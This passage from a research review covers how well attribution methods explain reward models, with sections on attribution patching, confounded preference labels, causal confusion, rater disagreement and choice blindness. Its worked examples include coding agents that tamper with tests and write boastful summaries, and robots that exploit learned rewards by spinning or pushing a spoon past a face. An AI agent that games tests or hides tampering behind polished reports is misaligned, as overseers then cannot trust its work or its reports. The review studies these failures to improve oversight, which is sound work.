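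A model may attend strongly to something that counts against its prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, replaced the part of each input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model's confidence fell. Confidence rose for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a sign, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Scores on the usual tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, were nearly the same whether or not the attribution had the right sign, so an attribution can score well on them even if it presents a feature that lowers the reward as one that raises it.

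Testing attention for sign is fair even though attention weights have none, because Chan and colleagues' Attention Based Credit gives every token's reward a sign and can get it wrong.

Training attention to match human marks doesn't reliably make it describe what the model computes either. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model's attention on the words that people had marked as expressing a sentiment. They masked each word to find the one the model relied on most, and measured how much of the attention went to words ranked above it. Lower scores are better, and random attention should score 0.5. On one dataset, training lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.10 when the model's prediction was right. On another, the score was still 0.69 after training, although people preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and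 the untrained in 18.0%, with the rest tied. The marks on the second dataset were longer, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra words caused the poor score. A reward model trained on event marks, as in *Tell me why*, could similarly end up with attributions that look right to people but don't describe what it computes.

### Learning what attention weights mean

A modern transformer has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and researchers have often just averaged them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead measure which heads are informative. Their method, AT2, removes random parts of the input, records how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same text, and learns a coefficient for each head that best predicts these effects:

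$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to part $i$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. Learning the coefficients takes 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, attributing a new text takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

On three language models, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that make many removals for every new example. Plain averaging did quite badly on one of the three, Phi-3.5-mini. So attention contains information about what a model depends on, but learning to extract it took thousands of interventions. This makes the older results look better, but it also gives a reason to distrust attention weights that nobody has calibrated this way.

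The method should carry over to reward models, with the score as the quantity to predict, but an auditor would have to choose the calibration examples carefully. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, and learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct. Coefficients learned that way may not hold for the failures that an auditor most wants to explain. AT2 removes parts by blocking attention to them, about half of the parts at a time. Its predictions match the effects of this blocking, but ordinary training doesn't include such gaps, so it remains uncertain whether the predictions describe what the model normally computes.

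### When gradient estimates fail

Researchers who study a model's internal components, such as attention heads, often use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. This takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from a gradient. If $a$ is the activation, $\delta$ the change to it and $M$ the output, the exact effect and the estimate are

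$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Wu and colleagues' P2T uses the same straight-line approximation, applied to token embeddings.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component itself, which had almost no correlation with the curvature that matters ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with it was worse than making no correction.

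Zhang and Wang's own correction computes the first term on the right, in one step or several small steps from $a$ to $a+\delta$. The table shows the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
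| Pythia-410M, choosing between two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works very well in the first row but barely helps with facts. In the second row, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The errors can also make important components look less important than they are. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but the gradient estimate ranked it 27th.

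An invented example shows how this could affect an audit. Suppose a reward model's penalty for tampering grows with the evidence $u$ until $u = 1$ and then levels off, so that the score is $-\min(u, 1)$. If $u = 3$ in the record, replacing the tampering with something neutral would lower $u$ to 0 and raise the score by 1. But the slope at $u = 3$ is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero. The curvature there is also zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate unchanged. The model would therefore appear indifferent to tampering because the evidence of it was so strong.

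*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Its method therefore measures a few well-chosen components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the other estimates.

An auditor may not need to estimate the effects of whole events. Attribution patching's estimates are useful when there are thousands of components or tokens, but a record with 50 steps needs only 50 extra runs of the reward model, each with one step replaced, although writing 50 good replacements is harder than doing the runs.

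### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved limits on a large family of methods. Their theorems cover attributions with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline.
- **Linearity.** If one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

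Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The impossibility theorems for such methods also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks satisfy. Under these conditions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the output responds to changes near the input may do no better than random guessing.

Suppose two reward models differ only in how they score the polish of an agent's summary, which is rated 0, 1 or 2. For those ratings, the first model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0, 1 and 0. The summary has polish 1 and the baseline has polish 0. Since only polish differs between them, completeness requires an attribution of +1 under both models. But increasing polish to 2 would raise the first model's score and lower the second's. An auditor therefore can't tell from the +1 whether training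 will push agents toward ever more polished summaries.

The theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, and a trained reward model may behave much more regularly. They don't cover attention weights, because those aren't complete. It is also still possible to answer a specific question by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which in this example means scoring a summary with polish 2.

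### A test on reward models themselves

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and from language models that write text. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted the tools of that research to reward models and tested two public ones, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, which makes 64 in all. Every component adds a vector to a running total, and the final layer turns the total into a score. Ignoring a constant and the contribution of the initial embedding, the score is

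$$r = \sum_{c=1}^{64} w_r \cdot v_c$$

where $v_c$ is what component $c$ adds and $w_r$ is the final layer's weight vector. The attribution of a component is its term in this sum.

Nadaf compared these attributions with activation patching. Patching replaces a component's activations on the preferred response with those on the rejected one and measures the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and of the patching effects.

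| Type of preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward component had the largest attribution (5.60) but a patching effect near zero. The first feed-forward component had the largest patching effect (30.31) but an unremarkable attribution. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for a late component, but nothing later can compensate for an early one.

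The attribution also measures only a component's direct contribution to the sum, while patching measures its total effect, including the changes it causes in later components. Replacing the first layer's output for every token is close to replacing the response itself, so a large effect is unsurprising. The negative correlations are therefore compatible with correctly calculated attributions, but they show that even an exact breakdown of a score can be a very poor guide to what would change it.

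The sample is small, with one preference pair for each type and model, and Nadaf advises treating the individual figures as point estimates. They are also sensitive to extreme values: on ArmoRM's correctness pair, an ordinary correlation gives +0.42 where the rank correlation gives +0.125. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, and by default the library approximates this with their plain average. Most importantly for an audit, the 64 components are parts of the network rather than events in a trajectory, so a method that ranks layers badly could still rank an agent's steps well. Nadaf names step-level attribution as a gap in the library.

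### Weights that enter the score directly

Preference Transformer seems to avoid some of these problems. Its score is defined as the sum of $w_t \hat r_t$, so an auditor doesn't have to guess how the attention weights affect the output. Raising $\hat r_t$ by 1 with everything else fixed would raise the score by exactly $w_t$.

But Jain and Wallace's models had the same structure. Moving $\theta$ inside their sum gives

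$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

which is a weighted sum of one number per word, just as Preference Transformer's score is a weighted sum of one reward per step. Their attention weights also entered the output directly, and still agreed poorly with the effect of leaving words out. The agreement was much better when $h_t$ described only word $t$. In Preference Transformer, the reward at step $t$ comes from a vector that summarizes everything up to that step, so it resembles the models that did worse.

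Suppose an agent alters a test, runs the tests and writes a summary. The reward model gives the summary step a low reward because of the tampering earlier in the record. For simplicity, its weights stay the same in every version.

| Version of the record | Step rewards | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, −2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Agent leaves the test unchanged | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 |
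| Bare statement replaces the summary | 0, 0, −2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −1.4 |

The weight spikes at the summary, and $w_t \hat r_t$ assigns it the entire penalty. But replacing the summary doesn't change the score, while replacing the tampering raises it by 2.1. The weights and products are exact, but an auditor who took them as measures of each event's importance would blame the wrong event. In a real model, replacing an event would also change the weights, since each weight depends on the whole segment.

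Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that tracing a language model's answer straight back to the prompt misses influence that passes through the model's intermediate reasoning. Their method estimates how much each piece of text influenced each later piece, then adds up the influence along every path. This improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. An auditor could trace a spike in Preference Transformer back through earlier steps in the same way, but the method discards negative influences, so it would not distinguish a penalty from a reward.

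Another option is to limit the mixing. Chrysostomou and Aletras added a score for each word that doesn't depend on its context. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, removing the top word flipped 14.0% of decisions, up from 11.7% without that score. When they ranked words by attention alone, the figure fell from 8.4% to 7.3%, so this is at best a partial fix.

Preference Transformer's weights may still be right in particular cases. In the failed AntMaze run, the weights spike when the robot flips over, and the model may well depend on that event. One could check this directly by restarting the simulation just before the flip, having the robot walk normally instead, and scoring the new segment. Every frame would be physically possible, but the later steps would change too, so the result would combine the effect of the flip with that of everything that followed from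 it.

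## Whether the reward model depends on the same events as the overseer

Suppose an auditor runs that check on the failed AntMaze segment, and replacing the flip raises the score by about as much as the weights implied. The auditor would then know that the reward model depends on the flip. But the labelers might have marked the robot down for something else, such as the time it spent on its back or its failure to reach the goal. A robot that flips over usually also spends time on its back and fails to reach the goal, so a model can predict the labelers' choices from any of the three.

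A reward model learns about overseers only through their labels. If two models predict the labels equally well but depend on different events, perfectly faithful attributions for them will differ, and neither has to match the events the overseer depends on. It therefore matters how far the labels determine which events a model depends on.

### Different contributions, same preferences

In Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes no prediction, as in the example of the stumbling robot, because the weights sum to 1:

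$$\sum_t w_t (r_t + c) = \sum_t w_t r_t + c\sum_t w_t = \sum_t w_t r_t + c$$

Adding $c$ to every $r_t$ raises every segment's score by $c$. The difference between any two scores stays the same, so preference labels cannot determine $c$, however many are collected. But the contribution of step $t$ changes from $w_t r_t$ to $w_t r_t + c\,w_t$.

| | Weights | Rewards | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
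| Original | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1, −1, 1 | 0.2, −0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 |
| With $c = 2$ | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 3, 1, 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 |

In the first row, the middle step counts against the agent and outweighs the other two together. In the second, all three steps count equally in the agent's favor. The two models predict exactly the same choices.

The scores of reward models for text are even less constrained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that they can shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing any preference between two responses to the same prompt. It therefore advises against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

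Fixing the average reward at zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity, because a negative contribution then means that a step was worse than average. Comparing an event with a replacement also works, because the scores of the original and edited records both shift by $c$, so the difference between them stays the same.

It is also hard to separate weights from rewards using the labels. For example, on a single three-step segment, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with rewards of 1, 2 and 1 give contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.2. Equal weights of one third with rewards of 0.6, 3.6 and 0.6 give the same contributions. An auditor who reads the weights as the overseer's attention would conclude from the first set that the overseer concentrated on the middle step, and from the second that they watched all three steps equally.

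This second equivalence doesn't always hold across a whole dataset. In Preference Transformer, the reward at a step depends only on that step and earlier ones, while its weight depends on the full segment. If two segments start the same way but end differently, their shared opening steps have the same rewards but can have different weights. So a model with equal weights can't always reproduce the contributions of a model with unequal weights.

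A flexible enough model with equal weights could still reproduce the totals, which are all that the labels constrain, because its reward at the last step may depend on the entire segment. It could give the first two steps a reward of 0 and the last step a reward of 4.8, for the same weighted total of 1.6. If it did this for every segment, it would predict the same choices as the original model while giving reward only at the last step. Training probably doesn't produce anything so extreme, but the network's design and the training procedure would be the reason, not the labels.

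These ambiguities affect only how a score is divided. In each case the models agree on every segment's score, apart from a constant, so editing an event would change all their scores by the same amount. A more serious problem is that models can fit the labels and still respond differently to an edit.

### Events that occur together

Suppose coding agents that tamper with tests also tend to write boastful summaries. In 950 of 1,000 comparisons, one agent does both and the other does neither. In the remaining 50, the agents differ only in whether they tampered. Raters care only about tampering, which lowers an agent's reward by 2 units, so 88% of the time they choose the agent that didn't tamper.

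A reward model that penalizes tampering will match about 88% of the labels. One that penalizes only boasting will do equally well on the 950 comparisons but perform at chance on the other 50, so it will match about 86% overall. A developer could easily overlook that difference, but faithful attributions would trace the penalty to tampering in the first model and to boasting in the second.

Training may also split the penalty between the two events. A model that subtracts 1 unit for each event makes the same predictions as the correct model on the 950 comparisons. On the other 50, it gives the honest agent a 73% chance of winning instead of 88%, which is a small error on a small part of the data. Common regularizers that penalize large parameters also favor this solution. The model's attributions would then assign half the penalty to boasting, though no rater objected to it.

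More data of the same kind helps only to the extent that it includes comparisons that separate the two events. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes a similar point about language model training. Paired responses often differ in many ways, some irrelevant to the preference, and the paper argues that an ideal pair would differ in a very controlled way. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by contrast, the two responses are just replies to the same Reddit post.

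We also can't learn anything from labels about what both candidates share. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and economic or physical security. The 21 language models they tested varied much less. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from a model contained none that favored tradition, or none that favored security. Standard training methods couldn't learn preferences for those values from such data.

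A small attribution can mean that overseers didn't care about an event, or that they never compared agents that differed on it. If every agent in a dataset runs the tests, the labels can't show whether overseers value running them.

### High accuracy from the wrong features

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The same confusion can occur when a reward model learns from preferences.

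In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. A program with a known reward function labeled 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each task. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, trained a robot on the learned reward, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

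| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor training of the robots. On every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robot trained on it than to the robot trained on the true reward.

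In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the training data, high reward was weakly correlated with high joint speeds. The reward model learned this correlation, so the robot could get a high predicted reward by spinning very fast.

The feeding error is harder to spot because it involves a feature that does matter. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backward, toward the face, usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to favor movement in that direction instead of reducing the spoon's distance from the mouth, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed behind the person's head. In an ordinary trajectory, an attribution would correctly highlight the spoon's approach to the mouth, but it wouldn't show that the model would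 also reward moving the spoon past it.

Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant features from the reaching task greatly improved the robot's performance. They also tested two kinds of imperfect labeling, one random and one in which the labeler skipped pairs of poor trajectories. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots did far worse. In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. The model instead gave more weight to a joint angle and to parts of the robot's action that had no bearing on the reward.

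Feedback on agents can closely resemble the hidden food example. A rater may judge a website by looking at it, while the reward model receives only the agent's code and messages. If the page looks broken, the model has to predict the rater's displeasure from text that tends to accompany broken pages. Its attributions will point to that text, even though the rater may never have read it.

These experiments used small networks and simulated labels, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often large reward models fail when trained on human feedback. The data were also less varied than the number of labels implies. A set of 324 trajectories forms exactly 52,326 pairs, which suggests that the labels covered only a few hundred distinct attempts at each task. More varied trajectories might have exposed some of the errors.

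The study also provides some support for using attributions, since gradient maps helped Tien and colleagues find out what their reward models had learned, including the misplaced reward for joint speed. But they could recognize it as a mistake because they knew the true reward. An auditor who found the same attribution in a model of human judgments wouldn't know whether the model had learned the wrong thing or the raters liked fast movement.

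### Reward models that disagree

Auditors can look for this problem without knowing the true reward. They can train several reward models on the same labels and compare their attributions. If the attributions differ, the labels probably don't determine which events matter.

Reward models trained this way do disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on data like their training data. The models diverged on other kinds of data, and agreed less if their underlying language models had been pretrained from different random starting points. Their disagreement tended to grow as language models were optimized to score well on them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on one preference dataset and had them score the same responses. On each of four test sets, the variance of a response's score across models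 averaged above 4, or a typical spread of about 2 units. For comparison, a response that scores 2 units above another should be preferred 88% of the time. The paper also showed that the models did not differ only by added constants.

Neither paper compares attributions, and models that give different totals could still rank the same event as most important. But the models' totals differ by more than a constant, so they can't all be accurate about how much the events matter.

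Some of the differences may come from training choices unrelated to the rater. If a reward model ranks two trajectories in the wrong order, either raising the better one's score or lowering the worse one's will fix it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, favor lowering the worse one because they expect hand-written rewards to be too generous. This is a sensible way to repair such a reward, but an auditor who examined the corrections would mostly see penalties for bad events, even if the labelers had been reacting to good ones.

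Combining attributions from several models is reliable only if the models make different mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine explanations based on different signals of what users want, such as ratings, behavior and text. Its method takes the median attribution for each feature. If three signals give attributions of −0.5, −0.4 and +0.9, the median is −0.4, so one badly distorted signal can't reverse the sign. Under the paper's assumptions, the medians recover which features matter and in which direction if more than half of the signals are undistorted. Recovering the sizes of the attributions also requires outside evidence about each signal's scale.

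Ten reward models trained on the same labels may all learn the same mistake if those labels link boasting with tampering. Agreement among them is therefore much weaker evidence than disagreement. Agreement would be more convincing if the models had learned from different raters judging different kinds of agents.

### Judgments that depend on what the agent could have done

So far the overseer has judged a trajectory by the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox and colleagues, proposes that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best the agent could have done. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

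$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that an agent can still obtain from state $s$.

Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward for each step and gets 10 for reaching the goal. Robot A starts 5 steps from the goal and walks 3 steps away from it, while Robot B starts 8 steps from the goal and walks 3 steps toward it.

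| Robot | Sum of rewards | Best total at start | Best total at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, walking away | −3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| B, walking toward the goal | −3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The summed rewards are equal, so a rater who judged by them would have no preference. A rater who judged by regret would choose robot B, as most people presumably would. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

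A reward model that adds up step scores can still fit these choices by giving each step away from the goal −2 and each step toward it 0. Its attributions would locate the right steps, but the scores would measure how much worse each step was than the best alternative. This can mislead an auditor when the alternatives change. If someone opens a shortcut beside robot B, any overseer who knows about it would consider the robot's walk along the old route a mistake, but a reward model that sees only the robot's movements would give the walk the same score as before.

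Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for preferences between whole trajectories instead of short segments, to reduce problems caused by a wrong model of how people judge. This likely helps because ranking two trajectories by regret gives the same order as ranking them by summed reward if they start in the same state and both run until the task is over. In the formula, their starting values are then equal and their ending values are zero. But longer trajectories make it harder to tell which event mattered.

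### Many raters, one reward model

Suppose half the raters penalize tampering by 2 units and ignore tone, while the other half penalize a curt tone by 2 units and ignore tampering. When two agents differ only in tampering, the first group chooses the one that didn't tamper 88% of the time and the second group 50%. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.8 units. The same calculation gives the same penalty for a curt tone.

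The reward model would predict the group's choices correctly, and its attributions could be perfectly faithful, but they would describe a rater who is mildly bothered by both events, and no such rater exists. If half the raters liked an event as much as the other half disliked it, the model would learn a value of zero for that event, even though it had influenced every rater.

Raters often disagree about which response is better. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from pure error. They add that major public datasets hide disagreement because they either have one rater per example or combine several ratings into a single label.

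*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) traces some disagreements to how people rank principles. If someone tells a chatbot that they are tired and can't concentrate, one rater may want the most accurate answer, another a referral to a doctor and a third some reassurance. Buyl and colleagues measured these priorities in two safety datasets and found that reward models fine-tuned on human preferences could match them closely. This is good evidence that reward models can learn what a group of raters cares about overall, but the study covers broad principles and doesn't separate one rater from another.

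An auditor can model raters separately if the data record who gave each label. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, raters disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, though raters overall preferred lists. Letting the weight on this feature vary by rater improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%, using 16 conversations from each rater. An auditor could fit rater-specific weights for events in the same way, but would need enough labels from each overseer to estimate them.

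### Audits that recover what raters favored

Audits of whole datasets give the best evidence that labels can reveal what raters care about. Movva and colleagues' audit, which found the preference against refusals on LMArena, gets its features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a learned list. A language model converts each response to a vector, and the input is the difference between the vectors for two responses. The list has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. The method keeps a feature's written description only if the description predicts the feature's value on new pairs.

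The features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data reached 0.766. A few readable features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

A more direct check used the reasons that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices, which the method did not use. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether any of the four active features matched the rater's reason. At least one matched in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The written reasons may not be the raters' real ones, but they would be unlikely to match this often if the features were unrelated to the raters' concerns. The random baseline is high, though, and about 40% of the reasons matched no active feature.

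Acting on the results by relabeling the harmful LMArena examples also raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing gives 25%.

But a feature that predicts raters' choices may not be what they were reacting to, and one of the audit's findings looks like an example. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The raters didn't seem hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters probably disliked the irrelevance. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability itself. A faithful attribution would then point to the sentence the raters disliked, but the model would have penalized it for its topic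 rather than its irrelevance.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead summarizes a dataset as a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles, such as selecting the more polite response, that could explain individual choices. The method merges similar principles and keeps those that best predict the labels. It then tests whether a language model can use the list to reproduce choices on new pairs.

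Findeis and colleagues first tried this on small datasets built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the recovered principles often closely matched the rules. They also reversed every label in a dataset of human preferences, so that a language model's default choices would be wrong. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without the principles and 61% with them, so the method evidently learned something from the labels themselves. On ordinary data, the method showed that raters tended to favor overly long answers and numbered lists.

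The paper notes that its results can't verify that the raters used the principles, and that several different lists may explain the same data equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that lists produced by different language models differed considerably in content but could reproduce choices about equally well.

Even a fixed list of principles left much undecided. Clifford and colleagues applied the same list in two ways, by giving it to a language model and by counting how many principles favored each response. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. The language model was right more often (64.5% against 60.7%), but it could fill gaps in the list with its own preferences. After the researchers refined the principles, the methods agreed on 78% of choices, and counting was right nearly as often as the language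 model (64.6% against 65.5%). The refined principles evidently explained more of the choices by themselves.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds its principles from people's stated reasons, then scores them by how well they predict preferences. This is attractive for an audit because a principle must both come from something a person said and fit what people chose.

Other recent work tests whether an audit of preference data can predict the effects of training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguished preferred from rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then trained a language model on the data and measured how its responses changed. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompts.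 They also found examples that favored complying with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe after training.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested several ways to counteract unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, that they had taught by altering 5% of the training data. One subtracted a measure of the trait from the reward. Another added a prompt during training that asked for the trait, so that the model had less reason to adopt it in general. Most methods substantially reduced the trait.

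These audits all look for features that recur across many responses. They don't locate events within a trajectory or show what decided a particular judgment. An auditor could try to extend them by treating each step of an agent's record as a separate text, but it would be difficult to start with coding agents. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, because correctness may dominate people's choices on such questions and the study's vectors are unlikely to represent it. An auditor using a method with that limitation could detect that an agent's summary was polished but miss that the code was wrong.

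## Whether raters can say which events moved them

An auditor can ask raters which events affected their judgments instead of inferring this from a model, but raters can be wrong. In the invented coding case, the rater marked a test run that hadn't affected the judgment and left out a polished summary that had. Psychologists have produced both kinds of error in experiments since the 1970s, and a 2026 experiment found a related problem in people who rate AI responses.

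### Causes that had no effect

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When they have to give a reason, they work out what would plausibly have influenced them. Their answer is right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and usually wrong otherwise.

In one of their studies, 52 passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

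A less famous study is closer to an audit, because it edited a text and measured the effect. In it, 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Neither deletion changed the average emotional impact by even 0.1 on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would. The coding rater could have made the same mistake in marking the test run.

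Nisbett and Bellows tested whether such reports contain anything an outsider couldn't guess. Participants read a job application in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged her on four qualities and then estimated how each fact had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. The table shows the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report.

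| Judgment | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants reported almost exactly what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). For the other three judgments, the reports were close to the outsiders' guesses and far from the truth. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An auditor could apply this standard to event marks by having other people guess which events moved the rater.

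The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the three low ones are very imprecise, and researchers who later reanalyzed the experiment concluded that participants did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Their studies are good evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them, but they don't show how often raters are wrong.

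*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is properly about the process itself. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know the causes.

### Explanations of choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive. On some trials they secretly switched the faces, so that people had to explain a choice they hadn't made. People caught about 13% of the switches at the time, and gave reasons for "their" choice on the rest. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews confirmed participants had really missed the switches and weren't just afraid to speak up. Johansson and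 colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

Wu (2026), who gives the 13% figure in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on raters of AI output. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant praised an answer they had rejected, about why Lucifer is called the morning star, as specific and accurate, although it had factual errors.

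Participants probably missed fewer than the remaining 91% of swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the response they had chosen, so complaints about its quality didn't count. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a final questionnaire without having objected earlier. Some justifications also drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, so those participants remembered something of their decision.

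Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. People seem to notice more changes when they hold firmer views. Wu cites experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people caught a third to a half of the changes. A rater who feels strongly about tampering might be harder to fool than one choosing between two mediocre answers.

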